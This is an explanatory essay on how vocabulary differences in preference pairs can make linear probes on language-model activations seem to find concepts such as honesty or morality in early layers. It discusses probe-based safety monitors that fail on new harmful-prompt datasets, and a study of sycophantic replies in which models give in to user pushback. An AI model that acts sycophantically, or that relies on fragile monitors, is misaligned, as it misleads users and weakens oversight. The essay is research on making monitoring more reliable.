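# Lexically separable preference pairs and the layer at which a probe finds a concept

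## Probes, layers and preference pairs

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on the frozen internal activations of a language model to predict a label. The label might be whether a statement is honest, or whether people preferred one answer to another. If the probe predicts the label correctly on new texts, the activations carry information about the label. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, so researchers usually fit one probe per layer and plot accuracy against layer. Many studies use this curve, called the layer profile, to infer where in the model a concept such as honesty, morality or human preference first appears.

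The layer at which a probe finds a concept depends heavily on the test texts. These usually come in pairs, one on each side of the distinction, and the two sides often contain different words. A probe can then separate them in the first layers by vocabulary alone, which makes the model seem to encode the concept earlier than it does.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. For each token, the model looks up a vector, called the input embedding, in a table that it learned during training. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers. The lookup does not depend on context, so "bank" gets the same vector beside "river" as beside "loan".

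The vectors then pass through the transformer layers (Llama-3-8B has 32). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "river" can affect the vector at "bank". A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In models that predict the next token, attention only moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so only the final position can collect information from the whole text.

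Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer $\ell$ for a text $x$ as

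$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{attention output}_k + \text{feed-forward output}_k\big)$$

where $h_0(x)$ stands for the input embeddings. That term stays in the sum at every depth. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do delete things. So the identity of a word is there for a probe to find from the very start, and it may remain available for many layers.

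### A layerwise probing study, step by step

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a fairly typical protocol to probe for moral content, mainly in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers.

One of the datasets has 240 pairs, each with a morally loaded sentence and a neutral sentence that differ in a single word. The experimenter sets some pairs aside for testing and keeps both sentences of a pair together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe could do better on a test sentence because it was trained on a nearly identical one.

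Next the model runs on every sentence, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at each layer. The model's weights do not change.

A sentence of ten tokens yields ten vectors per layer, but the classifier takes only one. Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens, and last-token readout keeps only the activation at the final token. Both are common. Reblitz-Richardson and *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) use mean pooling, while *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), which looks for the Big Five personality traits, uses last-token readout.

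A probe's result at the lowest layer can depend on whether it reads the last token's embedding or the average over all tokens. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tested both on Llama-3-8B with probes for the concept of ambition. At layer 0, the input embedding before any transformer layer has run, the last-token probe scored close to chance (50%), while the probe on the averaged embeddings scored 87%. The average did better because it includes every word. The final token's embedding at that layer holds nothing about the rest of the sentence, and the token is often just a full stop or a quotation mark.

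With one vector $v_\ell(x)$ per sentence and layer, the experimenter fits a linear classifier at each layer separately:

$$p_\ell(x) = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot v_\ell(x) + b_\ell)$$

Here $w_\ell$ has one weight per dimension, $b_\ell$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might memorise the training data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check for this, which is to train the probe on randomised labels that it could only learn by memorising. Linear probes tend to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, and the gap tends to be smaller for nonlinear probes.

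The last step is to score each probe on the unseen pairs and compare accuracy across layers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) observes that most probing studies report only accuracy and discard the learned weights, so conclusions about where a concept is located usually rest on this comparison alone. Reblitz-Richardson calls the first layer with accuracy of at least 0.6 the onset layer, and the layer with the highest accuracy the peak layer. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* adds the centre of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy.

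These summaries are crude. One of Reblitz-Richardson's datasets has 40 test pairs, or 80 sentences. If the sentences were independent, the accuracy of a probe performing at chance would have a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so the 0.6 threshold is less than two standard errors above chance. With 16 layers, one may cross the threshold by luck. The centre of mass does not measure how accurate the probe is overall. An accuracy profile that is flat at 95% has the same centre of mass as one that is flat at 55%, about halfway up the model.

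Even a clean profile shows only that a classifier can decode the label from the activations, not that the model uses that information. Belinkov attributes this gap to the procedure, in which the experimenter trains the probe after the model and the probe's score is not connected to the model's own task. The experiments in Belinkov's review give mixed evidence. In one, researchers used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at examples that test subject-verb agreement. In another, researchers removed linguistic properties that probes had found, and high probe accuracy did not reliably predict a large drop in language modelling performance.

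*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. The paper trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets to predict which bracket closes next. A probe could decode the nesting depth from the residual stream (its predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67 on the harder versions of the task), but removing the directions it found did not lower accuracy at all. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on long-distance matches by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point. These models have two layers and one attention head each, so the result shows that the gap can exist but not how common it is in large models. Further interventions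 suggested that depth information does feed into the attention step, so calling it "unused" would be too strong.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes find little in them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing some middle-layer activations flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count there.

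### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two completions of one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human judgements of such pairs guide a model's training. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the model on the pairs directly, raising the probability of chosen completions relative to rejected ones.

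Preference pairs also suit probing because the labels already exist, the two sides share a prompt, and the difference between them is what the training was meant to teach. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used such pairs for both training and probing in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three open models with six preference-training methods on versions of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and then probed the models for preference at every layer.

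The input to their probe is the difference between the final-token activations for the chosen completion, $x_c$, and the rejected one, $x_r$, written $\Delta x = x_c - x_r$. The probe is trained to label $+\Delta x$ as 1 and $-\Delta x$ as 0. The subtraction should remove much of what the shared prompt contributes, but it doesn't remove differences in wording between the completions.

Researchers can also use preference pairs to change a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a method that subtracts the average activation for unpreferred texts from the average for preferred ones and adds the resulting vector to the model's activations as it runs. If the behaviour shifts, that is some evidence that the direction has a causal role. Probe accuracy alone cannot provide such evidence. But the vector comes from the same pairs, so it can reflect the same differences in vocabulary.

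Two pairs will serve as examples throughout. The betrayal pair comes from Reblitz-Richardson's moral dataset:

- "She betrayed the woman"
- "She greeted the woman"

The truth pair is an invented illustration:

- "I will tell her the truth, not what she wants to hear"
- "I will tell her what she wants to hear, not the truth"

The betrayal pair is strictly a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, and it has no prompt. Adding a request for a sentence before both halves and marking "greeted" as chosen turns it into a preference pair. The truth pair becomes a preference pair if the prompt asks how the speaker will answer a friend who wants an opinion on her novel, and the raters value honesty.

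The two examples differ in whether the texts in each pair have the same token multiset, which is the tokens of a text with their counts, ignoring order. In the betrayal pair the multisets differ, because "betrayed" occurs only in one text and "greeted" only in the other. In the truth pair they are identical, since both texts contain the same twelve words, once each, and one comma. A probe can get the betrayal pair right by associating "betrayed" with one label. Associating a word with a label doesn't help with the truth pair, where the label depends on which phrase "not" applies to.

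The readout also affects which pairs a probe can separate at layer 0. With mean pooling, the two halves of the truth pair have the same average (the next section explains why), so no probe can separate them. With last-token readout, no probe can separate the betrayal pair, since both halves end in "woman". A probe can separate the truth pair, since one half ends in "hear" and the other in "truth", but adding a full stop to both removes this difference.

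Lexical separability is how well a classifier can distinguish the two sides of unseen pairs using only token counts. It is a property of a dataset, not of a single pair. If each pair had contrasting verbs that appeared in no other pair, the two sides of every pair would differ in wording, but a classifier trained on token counts would learn nothing it could apply to the test pairs. In real collections, words such as "betrayed" and "stole" usually recur across pairs, and on the same side.

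### Two readings of an early success

High probe accuracy in the first or second layer may mean that the model encodes the concept there, or that the two sides of the pairs contain different words and the probe is detecting those words. Both would produce the same layer profile. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this about the single-word moral pairs, and interprets that probe's early success as a measure of how soon moral vocabulary becomes separable.

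Even a carefully built dataset can still leave the ambiguity in place. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to keep wording from revealing the label. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without, that kept the template's structure. In one positive example for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year. In the matching negative example, Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The structure is similar, but "aim", "reach" and "million" appear only in the positive example. Averaged input embeddings scored 87% on this dataset, and the researchers note that the averaging works "much like in a bag-of-words model".

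They also ran the usual controls, and accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer when they randomised the training labels. That is good evidence that the probe depends on a real relation between activations and labels. It doesn't show whether the probe relies on the concept or only on the words, because randomising the labels also breaks the relation between words and labels. A probe that had learned only that "aim" goes with ambition would pass the same control.

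Another experiment in the same paper more strongly suggests that the model goes beyond vocabulary. The authors ran their probes along 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. At layer 13, the last-token probe rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell afterwards, while the probe on the running average did not show this pattern. The authors conclude that the model's own computation partly produces the pattern. I think that is likely, in the sense that something must keep recent text distinct from the rest of the story, and a plain average does not. But attention could do this by copying ambitious-sounding words to the current position, and the probe could still be detecting those words.

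The same worry applies to probes that developers might use as safety monitors. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes that detect malicious prompts. On Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model from Google, one probe scored 99.6% on prompts from the dataset it was trained on and 34.2% on AdvBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The drop shows that the probe had learned something specific to its training set, but not what it was. To test whether it was the wording, the paper compares the probes with simple classifiers that use only words and short word sequences, without access to the model.

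Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. For a probe on preference pairs, the answer depends on what a classifier could score from the words alone.

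## Why word counts can be read from the first layer

A linear probe on averaged activations at the input of a language model classifies text by its word counts. It gives each token a fixed weight and adds up the weights.

### The average input is a weighted word count

Let $c_v(x)$ be the number of times token $v$ occurs in text $x$, $e_v$ its input embedding and $n$ the length of the text in tokens. Every occurrence of a token contributes the same vector, so the mean-pooled input depends only on the counts:

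$$\bar h_0(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v c_v(x)\, e_v$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then computes

$$w\cdot \bar h_0(x) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v c_v(x)\,(e_v\cdot w) + b$$

The number $e_v \cdot w$ is the weight the probe gives to that token, whatever surrounds it.

Here is the betrayal pair with invented embeddings of two numbers each. Suppose the trained probe has $w = (1, 0)$, so it ignores the second number.

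| Token | Embedding | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| She | (0, 2) | 0 |
| betrayed | (3, 1) | 3 |
| greeted | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| the | (0, 1) | 0 |
| woman | (1, 4) | 1 |

The average for "She betrayed the woman" is $(4, 8)/4 = (1, 2)$, and the average for "She greeted the woman" is $(0, 8)/4 = (0, 2)$. The probe scores the sentences 1 and 0, so any threshold between those scores separates them. "She", "the" and "woman" add the same amount to both scores, so the whole gap of $(3 - (-1))/4 = 1$ comes from the verbs.

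Unlike an ordinary word-count classifier, which can choose each weight freely, the probe gets all its word weights from the single vector $w$. In OLMo-2 1B, $w$ has 2,048 numbers, far fewer than there are tokens in the vocabulary. This restriction can help the probe on new texts, because words with similar embeddings get similar weights. If "robbed" has the embedding (2.9, 1), the probe gives it a weight of 2.9 even if the word never occurred in training. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general observation that embeddings are easier to learn from than n-grams, which are short sequences of words. A probe at the input may therefore beat a word-count classifier on unseen pairs even though it has no access to context. To detect this, researchers need a static-embedding baseline, which is a classifier on the average of the input embeddings, as well as a classifier on the word counts.

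The derivation assumes that the embeddings contain no information about position. The Llama and OLMo models satisfy this assumption because they introduce word order only inside attention. GPT-2 adds a vector $p_i$ to the token embedding at each position $i$, but the average is still independent of word order, because these vectors add $(1/n)\sum_i p_i$ to it, which depends only on the length of the text.

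The residual stream keeps the input embeddings in its sum, so the weighted word count is still one of the terms at every later layer. This matters because some studies never probe the input. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, records activations at the transformer layers but not at the embedding table, so the first point on the study's layer profile comes after one round of attention.

### Pairs with identical counts

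In the truth pair, $c_v$ is the same on both sides for every token, so $\bar h_0$ is the same too. No classifier, linear or otherwise, can give two different outputs for one input. It labels both halves honest or both dishonest, gets one of them right, and scores exactly 50%. (Adding the vectors in a different order may change the last decimal place, but such rounding differences are too small to matter in practice.)

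### When word weights hold on new pairs

Word counts can determine a label in weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest sense, the label is some function of the token multiset, meaning that a table could list every multiset in the dataset with its label. This is possible whenever no multiset occurs with both labels, which is true of almost any finite dataset, including one with random labels. Such a table cannot be used to predict the labels of texts that are not in it.

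A stricter requirement is that some linear function of the counts, $\sum_v u_v c_v(x) + b$ with word weights $u_v$ and a constant $b$, be positive for every chosen text and negative for every rejected one. This is still easy to satisfy on a small dataset. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trains a separate probe for each of six kinds of moral content, with 2,049 adjustable numbers per probe and 64 training texts. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 64 points under any labelling, unless some of the points are linear combinations of others. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the words carry the concept. The paper acknowledges that separation is easy at this size and focuses instead on whether the direction the probe finds is stable.

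The requirement that matters is that the weights also work on pairs the classifier has not seen. For a new pair with chosen text $x_c$ and rejected text $x_r$ of equal length, this means

$$\sum_v u_v\,\big(c_v(x_c) - c_v(x_r)\big) > 0$$

The probe's weights carry over to unseen pairs when "betrayed", or a word with a similar embedding, consistently appears on the same side. A layer profile plots accuracy on unseen pairs, so vocabulary can inflate that accuracy only when the weights carry over.

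Reblitz-Richardson draws the same distinction for a second set of moral pairs, which use milder contrasts such as "protect" and "humiliate". Each pair is made by swapping one word, so that word is a cue however mild the contrast. The useful question is therefore whether a probe works on pairs with different contrasting words, not "Can unigrams separate the data" (a unigram is a single word).

### Crossing prompts with completions

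Another way to control vocabulary is to balance it across prompts with a crossed design, in which each completion is chosen under one prompt and rejected under another. Suppose prompt $p_1$ asks for a frank opinion of a novel and $p_2$ asks for encouragement. Completion $a$ is "The ending drags badly" and $b$ is "The ending works beautifully". Raters prefer $a$ under $p_1$ and $b$ under $p_2$.

Let $P_1$, $P_2$, $A$ and $B$ be the total word weights of the four pieces. A linear word count scores each full text by adding the weights of its two pieces. The last column uses $P_1 = A = 1$ and $P_2 = B = 0$.

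| Text | Label | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ with $a$ | chosen | $P_1 + A$ | 2 |
| $p_1$ with $b$ | rejected | $P_1 + B$ | 1 |
| $p_2$ with $a$ | rejected | $P_2 + A$ | 1 |
| $p_2$ with $b$ | chosen | $P_2 + B$ | 0 |

The classifier ranks the first pair correctly only if $A > B$ and the second only if $B > A$. So it gets exactly one of the two pairs right, or ties on both, and its pairwise accuracy is 50%.

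Scoring the texts one at a time with a threshold of 1.5 labels three of the four correctly in the example. No choice of weights labels all four correctly, because the scores of the two chosen texts have the same sum as those of the two rejected texts ($P_1 + P_2 + A + B$), so the chosen texts can't both score above a threshold while the rejected texts both score below it. A classifier that only counts words can therefore reach 75% accuracy on single texts even though it is at chance within pairs.

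A fitted probe will often fall short of this ceiling. If the four texts are equally common, the usual training loss for a linear classifier is lowest when all four get the same score. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested an artificial version of the problem by embedding two hidden values, each +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and setting the label according to whether the values were equal. A linear probe reached 50.1% accuracy, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of pairs of dimensions, reached 100%.

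The quadratic probe succeeds because the label is a nonlinear function of the word counts. Let $s = +1$ for $p_1$ and $-1$ for $p_2$, and let $t = +1$ for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$. A text is chosen exactly when $st = 1$. The combined multiset contains the words of both the prompt and the completion, so a probe that can multiply $s$ and $t$ can compute the label at the input without word order. The model's feed-forward networks are also nonlinear, so they could form something like this product in the first layer that has both values at one position, and a linear probe would find it from then on. A crossed design therefore rules out little more than predicting the label from a linear function of the word counts at the input.

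Even that depends on the lengths of the completions. Mean pooling divides by $n$, so a longer completion dilutes the prompt more. Suppose both prompts have 8 tokens, with $P_1 = 12$ and $P_2 = -12$, completion $a$ has 4 tokens and $b$ has 16, and every word in the completions has weight zero. Under $p_1$ the averages are 1 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. Under $p_2$ they are −1 and −0.5. The probe ranks both pairs correctly by combining the prompt with the length of the completion. This can't happen if the completions have equal lengths or if the average covers only the completion's tokens.

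The four combinations must also be equally common. Lee and Kondor give a safety example in which the label marks a mismatch between prompt and response, either compliance with a harmful request or refusal of a harmless one. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In a balanced crossed design, any score that adds a prompt term to a response term has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Their linear classifier reached 0.906, so their data must have departed from the balanced case, perhaps because some combinations were rarer. The better of their two quadratic classifiers reached 0.976.

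### Last-token readout hides the words for one layer

In the ambition experiment by Abdelwahab and colleagues, the last-token probe scored near chance at layer 0 because its only input there was the final token's embedding. A researcher could mistake this result for proof that vocabulary does not reveal the label.

One attention layer is enough to end this. Attention at the final position computes a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point, $\sum_i \alpha_i V e_{x_i}$, where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention it receives and $V$ is a matrix learned in training. If the shares are equal, this is

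$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V e_{x_i} = V\,\bar h_0(x)$$

which is the mean-pooled input again, passed through a matrix. Models usually rescale each vector before attention, but the rescaled vector still depends only on the token, so the result is still a weighted word count. Real attention heads seldom spread their attention evenly, and $V$ may discard some directions. But a model has many heads, and the probe needs only enough of the average to tell the words apart.

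When word counts separate the preference pairs, a single averaging head could produce a layer profile with chance accuracy at layer 0 and a jump at layer 1. This profile can be mistaken for the model working out the concept in its first layer. A mean-pooled probe at the input or a text-only classifier would show that word counts are enough to separate the pairs.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) provides direct evidence that final tokens collect the identities of earlier words. It trained linear probes on simple sentences to identify the subject, verb and object from a language model's activation at the full stop. The probes were highly accurate, even though a full stop's embedding is the same in every sentence. They used the last layer, so the result doesn't show how early in the network this information reaches the full stop.

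### Word order after one or two layers

The guarantee for same-multiset pairs also ends once attention has run. Take the simplest possible attention, in which each position averages all the tokens up to and including itself, with no other information about position. The first token enters every one of these averages and the last token enters only one. After mean pooling, the token at position $j$ has a share of

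$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

Each half of the truth pair has 13 tokens, counting the comma. "Truth" is the 6th token in one half and the 13th in the other. Its share is about 6.9% in the first and 0.6% in the second. A linear probe could now separate the halves, and if every pair in the dataset had the form "X, not Y", the probe would only need to detect whether "truth" came early.

Two attention layers can also record which words are adjacent. In the first layer, a head at each position copies the token to its left, so the vector at "the" also contains "not". In the second, the final position averages these vectors, which gives it something close to a count of neighbouring word pairs. One half of the truth pair contains "not the" and the other contains "not what", so this count separates them even if the model has not computed what "not" applies to.

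*Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) measured how much a token's activation contains about its neighbours in BERT, a 12-layer model in which attention runs in both directions. A small classifier received the vector for one word and had to predict a nearby word from a vocabulary of 8,282. At layer 0, it was right 6% to 12% of the time. Accuracy peaked at 51.2% in layer 2 for the previous word, 62.3% in layer 3 for the next word, and 24.2% in layer 6 for words two steps away. The classifier was not linear, and models whose attention runs only backwards could not store the next word in this way. Still, two or three layers were enough for a fairly exact record of the adjacent words.

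From this they formulated the "context-only hypothesis", that a probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines are not enough to do so. Random labels test only whether the probe can memorise. Static embeddings contain no information about neighbouring words, so beating them shows that context helped but not how. If accuracy on a same-multiset dataset starts at 50% and rises in layer 2, the model may have computed which phrase is negated, or it may have stored which word follows "not".

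A mathematical result gives reason to expect word order to leave some trace. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models of the usual type, two different prompts almost surely produce different final-token activations. The difference between the two activations is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Finding one setting of the parameters that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts first differ at an earlier position, an attention head can be set so that the final position attends almost entirely to that token and copies it. Random initialisation avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the model into it. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons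 on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

The proof requires only that the activations differ, and the difference could be tiny or complicated. The proof doesn't show that a small probe can use this difference, or that what the probe learns works on new pairs.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this kind of result into an objection to probing itself. Mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, measures how much knowing a text $X$ reduces uncertainty about its label $Y$. A model computes its activations $h(X)$ from the text alone, and no computation can add information about the label:

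$$I(Y; h(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

By the data-processing inequality, a model's activations cannot contain more information about a label than the text they are computed from. If every text also has its own distinct activations, one could in principle recover the text from them, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the model.

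The mean-pooled input is an exception because it discards word order, so it can contain no more label information than the multiset of words. If each pair consists of two texts with the same multiset and opposite labels, the mean-pooled input contains no label information. In a balanced crossed design, it generally contains the full one bit, yet a linear probe extracts none of it. So even at the input, low probe accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that label information is missing.

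Layers differ, then, in how easily a probe can extract the label. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the idea with intercepted messages in code. In the standard mathematical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but most of it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any in that sense. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a class of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, which for a linear probe is the class of linear functions. *Data Checklist* notes that, under this definition, computing a new feature can increase usable information without violating the data-processing inequality. A transformer layer does this when it combines two words into one linearly readable feature.

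Training data also limits what a probe can extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) objects that the original argument needs a probe that matches the true distribution, which no finite dataset provides. It proposes a measure for limited data that reflects how easily information can be extracted, and this measure can increase as a model processes its input.

In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the word alone, but real estimates can fall short of this. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word embeddings, in eleven languages. For labelling parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of them. In Turkish its estimate was 4.2% lower, which they attribute to finite training data. On grammatical relations between words, a task that depends more on context, BERT did better in all eleven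 languages, but by at most about 12%. BERT is old and neither task is about preferences, but most of what those probes extracted was available from words without context, which a researcher could not have learned from BERT's scores alone.

On this view, high accuracy at layer 0 shows that vocabulary already makes the label easy to extract. The claim that the model itself has made the concept easier to extract is justified only if a probe at a later layer is more accurate than one that uses only the words.

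### How long token identity stays decodable

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how far up a model a probe can still identify the input tokens. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two models trained to produce text embeddings. At every layer, they used a linear probe to predict the input token at one position from the activation there. The probe applies a learned matrix to the activation and compares the result with every row of the model's input embedding table. They trained the probe on 50-token passages from Wikipedia and left the models unchanged.

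Token identity was easy to decode in the earliest layers. Decodability then declined and stayed low across roughly half the layers, around the middle of the model. It partly recovered, then fell again near the end, where the activations increasingly reflect the model's training task. Rizwan and colleagues warn against assuming that a model moves smoothly from words to meanings with depth.

Earlier work found a simpler decline. Kunz and Kuhlmann recovered words most accurately from layer 0 of BERT, and accuracy fell steadily until layer 11. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that lexical identity is easier to decode in early layers than in later ones, while inflectional features, such as tense and number, remain decodable throughout. The studies used different models and probes, so the rise in accuracy in the later layers is less certain than the high accuracy at the start, which all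 three found.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's activations are closer to those of a paraphrase or to those of a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. Errors in favour of similar words were most common in the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to decode, so the trough there does not mean that vocabulary stops mattering. Identifying the exact token from a whole vocabulary is also much harder than separating the betrayal pair, for which a preference probe needs only one direction along which "betrayed" and "greeted" differ. That direction may remain after the exact word has become hard to recover.

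Word information can therefore shape a layer profile well beyond the first layer. If the probe relies on vocabulary, the curve could dip in the middle and then recover because the words become harder and then easier for the probe to detect. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model encodes the concept twice.

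## How well words alone separate existing pairs

Researchers can find out what a probe could score from vocabulary alone by training a classifier on the words in the texts, without using the language model. The classifier's accuracy on unseen texts is the lexical floor. A probe's accuracy is evidence of something the model computed only if it exceeds this floor. Several recent probing studies include such a classifier, usually in an appendix.

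### TF-IDF and AUROC

Most of these classifiers start from TF-IDF, a way of counting words that gives rare words more weight. If a collection has $N$ texts and $n_v$ of them contain the word $v$, the basic version represents a text $x$ by one number per word:

$$\text{tfidf}_v(x) = c_v(x)\,\log\frac{N}{n_v}$$

In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word that occurs in all of them, such as "the", has a weight of $\log 1 = 0$, and a word that occurs in only ten, such as "betrayed", has a weight of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Common software adds a constant so that frequent words keep some weight. TF-IDF only rescales the word counts, so it contains no information about word order.

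Some studies also count bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. Their scores then measure slightly more than lexical separability, because bigrams can separate the two halves of the truth pair. A baseline that includes bigrams is a sensible comparison for a probe a few layers up, where attention may already have added information about which words are adjacent. Averaged input embeddings lack that information, so the fair comparison for a probe on them is a baseline that uses only single words.

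Most of the results below are AUROCs. Suppose two honest texts score 3 and 1, and two dishonest ones score 2 and 0. The honest text scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5. An AUROC is usually higher than the corresponding accuracy. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.986 corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%.

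### Matched stories about 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these measurements in *From Stories to Features*. They looked for a direction in activation space for each of 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety. For each concept and its opposite, such as admitting an error and hiding it, two language models wrote matched pairs of stories. The stories in a pair share a premise, characters, genre and language, but express opposite sides of the contrast. Each side has 1,000 stories, half from each model, spread over five languages.

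For the text-only test, the researchers represented 200 English stories for the concept and 200 for its opposite as TF-IDF vectors over single words and bigrams. They split the stories into five parts. They used four parts to compute the difference between the average vector for the concept and the average vector for its opposite, then scored the stories in the fifth part by how far they lay along that difference. They also built their activation vectors by subtracting averages, so the two methods differ mainly in their input.

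The median AUROC from words alone was 0.986 across all concepts, and 92% of concepts scored above 0.90. Removing 107 common function words, such as articles and prepositions, lowered the median only to 0.984. Activation vectors built from 128 stories per side had median AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997, depending on the model. The two tests aren't identical, because the activation test used stories in all five languages, but when words alone reach 0.986, a probe can score only slightly higher.

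The matched stories still differ in vocabulary, because people who admit mistakes tend to apologise. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. A classifier that used only this word would have an AUROC of about 0.60, since most stories on both sides lack it. "Admit", which appears in 76 stories on one side and 18 on the other, would give about 0.65. The high score comes from combining many weak cues like these, and a 300-word story can contain a lot of them. Deleting the few most obvious giveaway words from a dataset is therefore unlikely to lower the floor much.

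The least separable concepts tend to be distinctions of value or alignment. The AUROC was 0.719 for egoism and altruism, and 0.834 for truthfulness and lying. This makes sense, because a story about a donation can use much the same words whether the donor wants to help or to be admired. Honesty is therefore a better subject for probing than most concepts on the list, although words alone still separate its pairs far better than chance.

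### Sycophantic replies

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user at the expense of the truth or its own earlier position. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built conversations in which a user states a false claim or a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a stock phrase such as "That's definitely wrong." Two open models, Gemma-3-12B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then wrote the assistant's next reply. GPT-5 labelled whether the assistant gave in, and the researchers kept 500 examples with each label for each model and each type of claim.

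They trained a logistic regression classifier on the TF-IDF values of the replies, and linear probes on the activation at the end of the conversation. They trained the probes on a random 80% of conversations, used 10% for validation and the remaining 10% for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits.

| Model | Type of claim | TF-IDF AUROC | Probe AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
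| Gemma | Factual | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Gemma | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Llama | Factual | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Llama | Opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The replies help explain these scores. In one example, Gemma gives in with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" In another, it holds its position with "Okay, I understand you disagree." If a model uses stock phrases like these, a classifier can tell the replies apart by the phrases alone. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini cut each reply down to the part that best showed the assistant's position, which removed irrelevant text but probably made the phrases a larger share of the remaining text.

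Most of the gaps are too small to draw conclusions from. Each test set contains about 100 conversations, and at that size an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Averaging over five splits reduces the error, but by less than five independent samples would, because the splits come from the same thousand conversations. Only the gap of 0.08, for Llama's replies to opinions, looks substantial.

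Baez and colleagues take the gaps as a sign that the probes capture at least some structure "not recoverable from text alone". That is too strong, because activations can't contain label information that the text lacks. A gap shows only that this classifier failed to extract something from the text. The gaps may simply arise because the TF-IDF classifier had only the final reply, while the activations at the end of the conversation could also carry information from the user's claim, the assistant's first answer and the pushback.

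How well words alone separate the pairs also matters for the paper's main finding, that the two models represent sycophancy differently. A Llama probe trained on factual claims fell from 0.91 to 0.61 when tested on opinions, while Gemma's fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. Llama may have separate representations for the two types of sycophancy, or its sycophantic replies may use different phrases in the two settings while Gemma's use the same ones. Training the TF-IDF classifier on one type and testing it on the other would help distinguish these explanations. Using the directions to change the models' behaviour produced the same contrast, which is better evidence than the probe scores, though the directions were derived from the same replies.

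### High-stakes conversations

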